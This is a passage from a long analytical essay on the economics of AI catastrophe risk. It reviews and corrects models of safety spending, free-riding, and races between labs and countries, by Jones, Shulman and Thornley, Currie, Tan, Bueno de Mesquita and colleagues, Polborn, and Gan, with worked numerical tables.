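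They then propose a package of measures for the US government, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. This package is the source of the estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, in which $400 billion over ten years lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is ordinary cost-benefit analysis:

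- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, since a catastrophe might spare up to four ninths of the world's people.
- With 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

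The package passes the test easily, and about 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Several of these assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Assuming that reduction, along with a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

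Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, deliberately leave out future generations. They reason that a government that treated the loss of all future people as an overwhelming catastrophe would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would be acceptable to voters and would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

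Shulman and Thornley expect spending to reduce risk about 30 times as much per dollar as Jones does. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, while they expect $400 billion to remove 0.1 percentage points. The difference in lives saved per dollar is smaller, about 17 times, because the catastrophes Shulman and Thornley consider do not kill everyone. If AI safety spending were 30 times as effective as Jones assumes, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 1.2 percent of GDP a year.

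But we can learn little about AI from their package. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize, nearly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. A pandemic program can be effective partly because experts know what to buy. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing ordinary pandemics as damaging as Covid, which have no equivalent in AI. Their overall figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, which they defend by asking readers to imagine a large number of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

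### Who would pay

Jones's model has a single typical person who both pays for safety and receives all the benefits. Chevalier points out that Jones does not say who would do the spending. If national governments did, each would pay for protection that benefits the whole world.

Chevalier looks at asteroids to see how governments behave in this situation. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, to halve the risk that an asteroid devastates the country. This lowers the probability over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves roughly 4,000 American lives on average. The spending therefore implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. European governments spend about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing.

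This happened even though the technology works and the public supports it. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not do asteroid defense. Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries may also be waiting for others to pay. She expects this free-riding to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back gives up immediate economic gains, and others can exploit its caution by moving faster.

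A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail Shulman and Thornley's conservative test for the United States alone, since the benefit to Americans is $646 billion. It would be worth funding if several countries shared the cost.

AI companies have even less reason than governments to spend what a planner would. Jones writes that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly "Pareto inefficient," meaning that a different outcome could make someone better off and no one worse off. He asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. In the Stanford article, he describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A lab expects the others to carry on even if it slows down, and it may believe that it is safer than they are.

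None of this is in the model. Lashkari asked what the externalities are and whether private decisions are inefficient. Jones's equations are not enough to answer either question, because they calculate only what the typical person should spend, not what companies would spend if left alone.

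## What happens when rivals enter a growth model

Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats safety as one decision by the whole world. Carl Shulman objected to this, using nuclear weapons as his example. A world that decided together would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, since it would have nobody to fight. Governments built thousands of them because they feared being conquered, and getting richer does not remove that fear. Shulman concluded that countries and companies can keep paying for dangerous technology at any level of wealth.

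A defender of the model replied that societies neglect safety because much of the benefit goes to foreigners and later generations, and that the neglect of later generations matters far more. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as about Americans, it might spend ten times as much to reduce the risk. If it stopped discounting the future, it would spend many orders of magnitude more. Shulman answered that patience can make rivalry worse, since people who care about the distant future also care more about who controls it. For example, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preemptive war to prevent long-run totalitarianism.

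In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter asked whether society is so far from the optimum that more safety spending would do more good than more growth. Aschenbrenner agreed that it might be, but added that safety spending might help only temporarily, while faster growth permanently raises people's willingness to pay for safety. His answer assumes that richer rivals are more cautious, which Shulman disputes.

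### Counting only part of the loss

A simple way to move away from the planner is to let the decision-maker count only a fraction k of the loss. Jones does not do this, but the corrected version of his spending equation makes it easy. The numbers below are a new calculation with an initial risk of 10 percent and Jones's other baseline inputs:

e^(6.93·s) = 4.23 · k · (1 − s)²

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety each year for ten years. The first dollar of safety spending is worth $4.23 to everyone combined, so a decision-maker who counts a fraction k of the loss values that dollar at 4.23 · k dollars.

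| Fraction of the loss counted, k | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (planner) | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| 1/2 | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 1/3 | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| 1/4 | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| Below 0.24 | 0 | 10% |

Someone who counts half the loss spends 47 percent less than the planner would, a roughly proportional cut. When k, the share of the loss counted, is below about 0.45, the cut is more than proportional. Someone who counts a third of the loss spends less than a quarter of what the planner would, and someone who counts a fifth spends nothing.

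This happens because each halving of k cuts safety spending by about 7.5 percent of GDP, rather than by half. Later dollars buy less safety than earlier ones, so a decision-maker who values safety half as much stops spending at a level 7.5 percentage points lower. One who values it a quarter as much stops 15 points lower, which eliminates nearly the whole safety budget.

The same numbers apply to a group of equal countries that face a common danger. Suppose each country can pay for safety that protects all of them, but counts only the benefit to its own citizens. With two countries, k is 1/2, and with four it is 1/4. With five, no country spends anything, although together they would gain from spending 15.8 percent of GDP.

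For a company, k can be tiny. At a discounted value of $6.8 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion. A company worth $1 trillion that counted only its own value would have a k of about 1 in 2,300, so its first dollar of safety spending would return about a fifth of a cent. Safety spending would have to be roughly 550 times as effective as Jones assumes before the company would spend anything for this reason alone. It may still spend on safety to avoid ordinary accidents or to reassure customers and regulators.

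In the analysis so far, every decision-maker would welcome more safety spending by the others, and nobody gains by getting ahead. Shulman's objection concerns what happens when decision-makers do gain by getting ahead.

### Two teams in Jones's model

Lashkari points out that in both of Jones's AI models, someone chooses an action, either a safety budget or a number of years of AI use, that changes the chance of catastrophe and the quality of life if none occurs. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) adds a race to the model about years of use. It is a draft bachelor's thesis from the University of Bonn, dated February 9, 2026, and still contains some placeholders.

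Two teams each choose how many years' worth of AI to use. One starts with a lead, Δ, in the same units. The team with the larger total wins, and its choice sets consumption and the risk of extinction for both. The loser consumes a fraction b less than the winner. Currie calls b enmity and uses values of 0.2 to 0.3, partly because Japan's income per person in 1980, 35 years after it lost the Second World War, was 77 percent of the American level.

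With 10 percent growth, a 1 percent hazard and logarithmic utility, Jones's planner stops after 40 years, when v(c) reaches 10. The leading team would like to stop there too, but the follower could then overtake it. The leader therefore continues until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. In Currie's version, this happens when

v(c) = −ln(1−b) / (1 − e^(−δΔ))

The numerator is the well-being the follower gains by winning instead of losing. The denominator is the extra chance of extinction from the additional AI use the follower needs to overtake the leader. In Currie's main example, b is 0.3 and the lead is 1.8 years, so the right side is 0.357/0.0178, or 20. The leader uses AI for 139 years' worth of growth, and the chance of survival is 25 percent, compared with 67 percent under the planner.

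The wealth effect finally stops the follower. Under logarithmic utility, winning adds 0.357 to well-being however rich people are, while the value of being alive rises from 6 today to 20 at the end of the race. At that point, a 1.8 percent chance of dying cancels the gain from winning. A small lead is bad for safety because overtaking adds almost no risk, so people must become enormously rich before they refuse to do it.

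### An error that understates the danger

Currie's rule contains a mistake. To overtake, the follower has to use AI for another 1.8 years, which brings more growth as well as more risk. The rule counts the risk but not the growth. Including both gives

v(c) = [−ln(1−b) + gΔ · e^(−δΔ)] / (1 − e^(−δΔ))

The correction raises the right side from 20 to 30 and lowers the chance of survival from 25 percent to 9 percent. To stop where the planner would, a leader must now be about 29 years ahead, rather than the 3.6 years Currie gives.

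| | Years of AI use | Chance of survival | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, planner | 40 | 67% | 6.7 |
| γ = 1, race, draft's rule | 139 | 25% | 4.9 |
| γ = 1, race, corrected rule | 239 | 9% | 2.7 |
| γ = 2, planner | 4.5 | 96% | 6.1 |
| γ = 2, race, draft's rule | 13 | 88% | 5.9 |
| γ = 2, race, corrected rule | 16 | 85% | 5.8 |

Never using AI would give a well-being of 6, so the race leaves both teams worse off than if AI did not exist. The damage is much smaller when γ is 2. The logarithmic rows are not believable as forecasts, because consumption in the corrected race grows about 24-billion-fold.

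Even these numbers describe the best case, because the race has many equilibria and the table shows the safest. Currie says incorrectly that there is only one. The follower's choice has no effect if it loses, so it can choose a very high level of AI use without risk to itself, and the leader must match it to stay ahead. The less safe equilibria would not arise if the follower chose after seeing the leader's decision.

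A more dangerous technology can make this race safer. If the hazard rises from 1 to 2 percent a year, the chance of survival in the corrected logarithmic race rises from 9 to 17 percent, because overtaking carries twice the extra risk. At 5 percent a year, the race ends almost immediately, and the chance of survival is 97 percent. Currie notes that danger has this effect only if the teams know how dangerous the technology is. If they have to guess, the team that most underestimates the danger may race anyway.

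In Currie's second model, each team has one budget for computing power and another for safety. The leader chooses first and can discourage the follower in two ways. It can buy so much computing power that catching up would cost too much, or make its own AI so safe that the follower would accept losing. The leader may therefore spend more on safety than a planner would. The risk is still higher because AI arrives sooner, so comparing safety budgets alone could wrongly suggest that competition reduces risk.

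### When the rival will deploy anyway

In Currie's race, the follower adds danger by overtaking the leader. David Tan's paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers the case where the follower adds no danger. The equations here come from the May 2026 draft, which models two players, such as the United States and China, deciding when to deploy human-level AI.

Deployment costs I. With probability q, the AI is safe and gives its owner a prize worth V. Otherwise, both players suffer a loss D, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

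deploying first: q·V − (1−q)·D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1−q)·D

The expected loss is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A player prefers to go first whenever q·V exceeds I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Tan's planner counts both players' losses and deploys only if q·V exceeds I + 2(1−q)·D.

To illustrate the size of the gap with invented numbers, suppose the AI is 90 percent likely to be safe and costs $100 billion to deploy.

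| Loss to each player | Racers deploy if AI is worth | Deployer breaks even if AI is worth | Planner deploys if AI is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $111 billion | $1.2 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $111 billion | $11 trillion | $22 trillion |

Between the racers' threshold and the break-even point, a player deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this the "suicide region." It grows with the size of the catastrophe because a larger loss raises the break-even point without changing the racers' threshold.

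The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. Suppose the AI is worth $500 billion and the loss is $10 trillion. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of minus $650 billion, better than the minus $1 trillion from letting the rival do it. But if neither deploys, both get zero. Each would wait if it were confident that the other would too, so holding back is also an equilibrium. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a similar conclusion, but responds that the paper describes the choice before a race begins. Once a race is under way, Tan argues, each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

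This makes trust and monitoring more useful than the cancellation suggests. Tan expects that a leader that can verify its rival is far from deployment will take the expected loss into account and wait. But monitoring could backfire near the end, when a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy first.

The loss also re-enters the decision if the two systems are not equally safe, because a player then compares the danger of its own system with that of its rival's. If it must cut corners to go first, and this lowers the chance of safety from 90 to 88 percent, the extra two points of risk add $200 billion to its expected loss when the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. It then deploys only if the AI is worth at least $341 billion. Only the two points it adds deter it, since it expects the other ten from its rival in any case. If several developers reason this way, each can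 treat its own contribution as minor while total risk keeps rising.

The effect reverses if a developer believes that its own system is safer, because a greater fear of catastrophe then gives it more reason to go first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium." With the same numbers, a player that thinks its system is two percentage points safer than its rival's gains $200 billion in expected safety by going first. That is twice the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Both players could believe that their own system is the safer one, although at least one of them would be wrong.

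One of Tan's two proposed remedies is for a regulator to require a deposit from the deployer, who would forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. Tan calculates that to match the planner's threshold, the deposit would have to be twice the loss to each player, or $20 trillion in the example, and concedes that nobody could post that much when the loss is global ruin. This calculation assumes that the deployer loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. But as Tan describes the rule, the deployer would forfeit it even if the AI turned out to be safe. In that case, a deposit of $2 trillion would be enough, though that is still an enormous sum.

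The other remedy is to promise the loser part of the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive almost 48 percent of it for the winner to wait as long as the planner would. With an equal split, neither player would gain by going first.

### Whether wealth still slows the race

Tan's players value every dollar equally, so the paper cannot show whether they would become more cautious as they got richer, but Currie's model can. The table shows the wealth at which AI use would stop being worthwhile from the start, using the corrected rule and the same lead and hazard as before.

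| | Planner never uses AI | Rivals never race |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 55 times today's consumption | 24 billion times |
| γ = 2, loser consumes 30% less | 1.6 times | 4.9 times |
| γ = 2, loser consumes 90% less | 1.6 times | 74 times |

If γ is 2 and the loser consumes 30 percent less, then with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, people would reach the planner's cutoff in about 23 years and the rivals' cutoff in about 79. The wealth effect still occurs under competition, but more than half a century later. If the loser consumes 90 percent less, the delay is almost two centuries. With logarithmic utility, the effect is practically nonexistent.

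All of these results assume that the prize is extra consumption. Currie doubts that China would stop racing because the United States promised enough growth for everyone. The loser might also lose security or independence, which people may value more as their lives improve. In Currie's second model, the loser gives up a fraction of its future well-being instead of its consumption. If that fraction is 30 percent, a follower that cared only about the future would accept up to a 30 percent extra chance of extinction to avoid losing, however wealthy it was.

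Profit works in much the same way, because shareholders usually want a large company to pursue the next dollar of profit as eagerly as a small one would. Suppose moving faster would raise a company's expected share of the market from 40 to 60 percent. If the company cares only about expected profit, it will accept up to a one-in-three extra chance of losing everything, whether the market is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion.

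The wealth effect could still lead the rich people who run AI companies to be careful, but mainly if they believed their own decisions determined the total risk. An executive who thinks a rival will build the same system next month has little reason to give up the lead, however much they value their life.

Greater wealth can widen the safety gap. With γ at 2, doubling consumption makes a year of life about four times as valuable in dollars. If the loss in Tan's example grew by the same factor, from $10 trillion to about $43 trillion, the planner would wait to deploy AI until it was worth nearly $10 trillion instead of $2.3 trillion. Two players who each expected the other to deploy would still deploy it once it was worth $111 billion.

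## Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn: firms that divide resources between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an older model in which teams choose how carefully to build their AI, whereas Currie's teams choose how much AI to use and Tan's players choose when to deploy it. Each team has a randomly assigned ability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety level, wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The AI of a team that takes every precaution would not cause a disaster, but that team can lose to a less able one that takes fewer.

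If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, they all choose the same level:

safety = μ / (n · e)

Here μ is the range of possible abilities, n is the number of teams, and e is their enmity, which is 0 if a team does not mind losing and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution, while four teams accept a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each of the four wins only a quarter of the time, so its own precautions matter less to it.

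Information can also raise the danger. If two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When its lead is small, it has to reduce safety to stay ahead. In the two-team example, the average chance of disaster rises from zero to 42 percent. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that a race is usually less risky when everyone's position is public than when each side knows only its own. The exception is a race in which a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

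### One budget for two purposes

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety as it races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Safety spending lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. They find that splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and AGI more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

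An invented example with the same ingredients reproduces these results. The equations and numbers below are from the example, not from their paper.

Suppose N identical firms share a pool of resources. AGI would take one year on average if the whole pool went to speed, and two if half did. A firm's chance of building AGI first is its share of the industry's total speed. The chance that its AGI causes doom is half the fraction of its resources it spends on speed, so a firm that spends 50 percent on speed has a 25 percent chance of building an AGI that causes doom if it builds one. The first firm to build a safe AGI earns a prize, V, of $100 billion. Doom costs every firm D, also $100 billion, whichever firm causes it. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

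Before anyone knows who will win, each firm expects the arrival of AGI to be worth

E = (1−p) · V/N − p · D

where p is the chance of doom. In equilibrium, each firm chooses its split so that

(1−p) · V − p · D = p · (V + D) + w · E

The left side is what a firm gains by reaching AGI first. The first term on the right is what it loses by making its own system more dangerous to get there. The last term is the value of staying in the race, which the firm gives up when the race ends. That term includes w, today's value of a dollar received when AGI arrives. The sooner AGI arrives, the closer w is to 1.

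| Firms sharing the pool | Spent on speed | Average years to AGI | Chance of doom | Value of AGI to each firm, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 4.3 | 11.6% | $77 billion |
| 2 | 43% | 2.3 | 21.4% | $18 billion |
| 3 | 50% | 2.0 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 54% | 1.9 | 26.8% | −$8 billion |
| 6 | 57% | 1.8 | 28.5% | −$17 billion |

A lone firm that takes its time still gets the prize later, but a firm with rivals may lose it. Competition therefore makes staying in the race worth less and winning quickly worth more, so as more firms share the same total resources, they shift them from safety to speed. The first rival accounts for most of the added risk. Going from one firm to two raises the chance of doom by about ten percentage points, while going from four to six raises it by less than two.

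### Racing for a loss

The critical number in the example is three. With four firms, each expects to lose from AGI on average, yet none wants to stop. In today's money, a firm that stays in the race expects to lose about $7 billion. If it put everything into safety while the others carried on, it would expect to lose about $21 billion, because it would still suffer any doom they caused and could no longer win. If all four stopped, they would lose nothing. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

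Players in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also race at an expected loss, but they do so because of the size of the catastrophe relative to the prize. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, adding firms is enough. The size of the loss still matters, since the critical number of firms in the example is 2 + V/D, where V is the prize and D is each firm's loss from doom. The number rises to four if that loss is only half the prize.

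The critical number depends on a questionable assumption, that each firm would lose the same amount from doom however many firms there are. This is reasonable for the people who run the firms, who would lose their lives, but less so for shareholders, who can lose only the value of their shares. If doom destroyed $100 billion in total and four firms shared that loss equally, each would expect to gain about $6 billion from AGI, and no number of firms would make the expected value negative. But the chance of doom would be 38 percent instead of 27 percent, because each firm would have less to lose. So firms that expect to profit from AGI are not necessarily safer than firms that expect to lose.

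### When more competitors make a race safer

A year earlier, Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* finds that the risk is usually highest with two competitors and that further rivals reduce it. The paper starts from the Manhattan Project, in which some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire.

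In this model, each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. A player's chance of winning is its technology's strength raised to the power α, divided by the sum of all players' strengths, each raised to the power α. If a player's technology is 10 percent stronger than its only rival's, its odds of winning are 1.3 to 1 when α is 3 and 17 to 1 when α is 30.

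The risk depends only on the loosest restraints, so a player that is more careful than a rival gives up strength without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up with restraints as loose as the most reckless player wants. If strength is decisive enough, they drop their restraints completely, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

Polborn gives a formula for the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium when risk rises in proportion to looseness:

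chance of catastrophe = 1 / [1 + N²/(N−1) · (1 + π/N)/(α · π)]

Here π is the value of the prize compared with the loss from catastrophe. With π at 0.1, the formula suggests that extra players help a great deal. But it considers only small changes in restraint. With ten players and α at 30, it gives a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. At that point, a player that loosened its restraints by a tenth would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent and the chance of catastrophe by only two percentage points. It would gain by doing so, which means that the formula's answer is not an equilibrium. Allowing for larger changes gives higher numbers:

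| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, corrected | α = 30, formula | α = 30, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Two players are still the worst case, but in a decisive contest adding eight more helps much less than the formula implies.

The two models give different results because they differ in whose system can cause the disaster. In the example with a pool of resources, only the winner's AGI can cause it. A firm with many rivals rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness. In Polborn's earlier model, every player ends up with a working system, and any of these systems can destroy the world. A player that loosens its restraints bears the full extra danger whether it wins or loses, and it gains less from loosening them when it has many rivals. Whether an industry with more AI companies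 is safer therefore depends partly on whether the systems that finish second and third are also dangerous.

### The planner's split

A planner in the example maximizes today's value of what everyone can expect from AGI:

w · [(1−p) · B − p · L]

B is the benefit of a safe AGI to everyone, and L is the loss to everyone from doom. The planner's best split satisfies

(1−p) · B − p · L = p · (B + L) + w · [(1−p) · B − p · L]

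This has the same form as the firms' condition, but with everyone's benefits and losses. The benefit in the last term is also not divided by N, because society benefits from a safe AGI whichever firm builds it. The planner therefore has no reason to hurry for fear of losing to a rival.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth $10 trillion to everyone and doom costs $100 trillion. With three firms, Gan's number in a calibrated model, the outcomes are:

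| | Spent on speed | Average years to AGI | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 50% | 2.0 | 25.0% |
| Coordinated industry | 14% | 6.9 | 7.2% |
| Planner | 7% | 14.7 | 3.4% |

A coordinated industry weighs all three firms' losses against a single prize, which is enough to remove about 18 of the 25 percentage points of risk. Even if the planner accepted no risk, rivalry would still account for most of the gap between the competitive level of risk and the planner's. An agreement among the firms could therefore remove most of the excess risk, but this depends on each firm having as much to lose from doom as it could gain from AGI. If a firm would lose much less than the prize, even a coordinated industry would accept a high risk.

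### Why extra resources can help or hurt

Doubling every firm's resources in the example always brings AGI sooner. Its effect on the chance of doom depends on the number of firms:

| Firms | Chance of doom | With twice the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 28.5% | 28.9% |

With one or two firms, AGI has a positive expected value for each. More resources bring AGI closer, which makes staying in the race more valuable, so a firm has less reason to endanger the outcome by rushing. With six firms, AGI has a negative expected value. More resources bring the expected loss closer, and a firm can avoid that loss only by winning, so it spends a larger share on speed. With three firms, the expected value is zero, so bringing AGI closer makes no difference.

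Except for a lone firm, the changes are small, and they depend on how safety spending works. In the example, the chance of doom depends on the share of a firm's budget that goes to safety, so a firm that doubles both kinds of spending is no safer. If the chance depends on the amount spent on safety instead, extra resources can help even above the critical number of firms. In one formula where each additional dollar spent on safety removes the same fraction of the remaining danger, doubling the resources of six firms cuts the chance of doom from about 16 to 8 percent, although each firm initially expects to lose from AGI.

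This matters for policy because safety work is probably a mix of the two. Some tests cost the same whatever the company's size, while a more capable system may need more monitoring.

### Mergers, resource limits, promises and a public lab

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four policies can improve welfare in some circumstances: consolidation, regulation of resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public competitor.

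Mergers reverse the effect of splitting the pool. In the example, merging six firms into three lowers the chance of doom from 28.5 to 25 percent, and merging two into one lowers it from 21.4 to 11.6 percent. The largest gain therefore comes from creating a monopoly, but the example leaves out prices and political power, the usual reasons customers and governments fear one. Mergers could also raise the risk if every finished system is dangerous. In Polborn's earlier model with α at 3, going from ten players to two doubles the risk.

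Limits on resources, such as a cap on computing power, mostly just delay AGI. Halving the resources of six firms raises the average time to AGI from 1.8 to 3.6 years but lowers the chance of doom only from 28.5 to 27.9 percent. Halving a lone firm's resources raises the chance of doom from 11.6 to 14.5 percent, because the firm responds to slower progress by devoting a larger share to speed. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Merging six firms into two and doubling their total resources would lower the chance of doom to 20.8 percent, with almost all of the reduction coming from the mergers.

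A firm can also gain by promising to be careful, as long as its rivals believe it. Suppose one of two firms commits itself to spending 30 percent of its resources on speed instead of 43. Its rival now has less to fear from losing and cuts its own share to 39 percent. The chance of doom falls from 21.4 to 17.6 percent, and both firms are better off:

| | Firm that promises | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
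| No promise | $14.6 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Firm keeps its promise | $15.0 billion | $21.7 billion |
| Firm secretly breaks its promise | $16.5 billion | Less than $21.7 billion |

The firm that makes the promise gains little and its rival gains much more, so each would prefer the other to make it first. The firm would gain more by secretly breaking the promise than by keeping it, so the promise needs outside checks to be believable.

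A rule that binds both firms avoids these problems. If a regulator held each firm to 18 percent, each would expect $23.5 billion. Bueno de Mesquita uses this kind of reasoning to explain why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A common rule can benefit a company even if its managers care only about profit. Such a rule may still be laxer than the one a planner would choose.

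The cautious public entrant is a government-backed lab that puts more weight on safety than private firms do. UChicago Harris reports that such a lab could offer a safer route to AGI and also encourage private firms to be more careful, and compares it with a project in Switzerland. In the example, suppose the public lab has half as many resources as all the private firms combined, and that private firms earn nothing if it wins. The table shows the overall chance of doom:

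| | No public lab | Lab spends 20% on speed | Lab spends 40% on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 21.4% | 20.3% | 22.9% |
| Six private firms | 28.5% | 25.6% | 26.7% |

When two private firms are racing, adding a public lab that spends 40 percent of its resources on speed makes the race more dangerous, even though the lab is more careful than either firm. The firms speed up because they have another competitor for the prize. If the lab spends only 20 percent on speed, the firms still speed up a little, but the lab wins often enough to lower the overall risk.

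With six firms, the very cautious lab also has a tiny effect on the other firms, making them more careful because they expect to lose from AGI on average and a safe winner would spare them some of that loss. But nearly all the benefit comes from the chance that the lab wins. A government would therefore need to build a lab that could plausibly reach AGI first, and then resist pressure to make it race.

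### Choosing once, with a fixed budget

In the example, firms choose their split once and never change it. Real companies can react when a rival pulls ahead, a test reveals a danger, or a competitor turns out to have broken a promise. A lab close to AGI could also stop spending on speed and make its system safer before switching it on. In the example, delay helps only through firms' decision to spend more on safety, and nobody learns anything during the two years that a resource limit adds.

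In Polborn's earlier paper, complete recklessness is always an equilibrium when players make a single, simultaneous choice, because a player gains nothing by being careful alone. If players move one after another, only the safest equilibrium remains. They then can't settle on a needlessly bad outcome, but even the safest equilibrium can be very risky. Polborn also argues that the main results would still hold if greater strength cost money, except that high costs could prevent complete recklessness.

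The fixed pool is a stronger assumption for AI. A new company often brings new investors, chips and researchers instead of taking them from existing firms. Suppose four firms join the first two in the example, each with as many resources as one of the originals. The chance of doom rises from 21.4 to 29.1 percent, only slightly more than if the six had divided the original pool. The main difference is that AGI arrives after about seven months on average instead of 21. Anyone using the original result to argue for mergers would also need to know whether a merged company would keep all the resources of the firms it replaced.

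Success in the race can also change a company's budget. A company that releases an impressive model can raise more money and hire more researchers, which gives it another reason to favor speed early on. But a company that has pulled far ahead may be able to be more cautious later. A model in which each firm chooses only once cannot separate these effects, because it has no early or late stage. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that make decisions over time, so each can consider the other's progress before deciding whether to slow down.

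## Gan: how much faster three competing labs go than under a common rule

The labs in Li Gan's model also choose only once, but they choose how to use their computing power over a development period modeled month by month. Gan can therefore measure how competition affects the length of development as well as the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, three competing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research effort for all three and maximizes their joint payoff, development takes 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8 percent.

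### How development speeds up

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering work behind machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period.

Each lab's computing power, or compute, doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab divides it between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Capability rises at a speed of

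speed of progress = φ(F) · √(compute used for capability research)

φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold during the takeoff because better AI systems are better at AI research. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast. A lab that puts half its compute into capability research takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and 3 months to cover the second half.

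If a lab cuts the share of its compute spent on research from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff lasts only four months longer, 22 instead of 18, because compute keeps growing and the slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each stage. In a companion paper on risk ceilings and deadlines, Gan shows that after waiting a year, a lab could follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

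Safety researchers meanwhile build up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows by the same amount each month if the safety share stays the same. The hazard rate is

hazard = [state risk + transition risk × speed of progress] · e^(−S)

State risk and transition risk both depend on capability. With Gan's numbers, growth in safety knowledge halves the hazard at any given capability and speed about every eight months. In a full-speed takeoff, three quarters of the cumulative hazard arises in the second half of the capability scale.

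### The value of a month

A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger of systems already in use. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

When labs put half their compute into capability research, one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through extra exposure. The net reduction, V, is 0.083 with rounding, or 8.3 percent a month. That would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Without safety research, delay would only add danger, so V would be negative.

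Under the common rule, another month of delay lowers the labs' joint payoff by 0.25 percent, because they discount the future at 3 percent a year. As they slow down, less hazard remains to remove, so V falls. They keep slowing until another month removes only 0.25 percent.

A competing lab loses more from delay. Each lab that survives has a business worth B, and the market leader also wins a prize worth 3B. With three evenly matched labs, half of each lab's expected payoff comes from its chance at the prize. If one lab falls a month behind, its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Discounting adds 0.25 percent, so the total loss from a month's delay is 2.75 percent.

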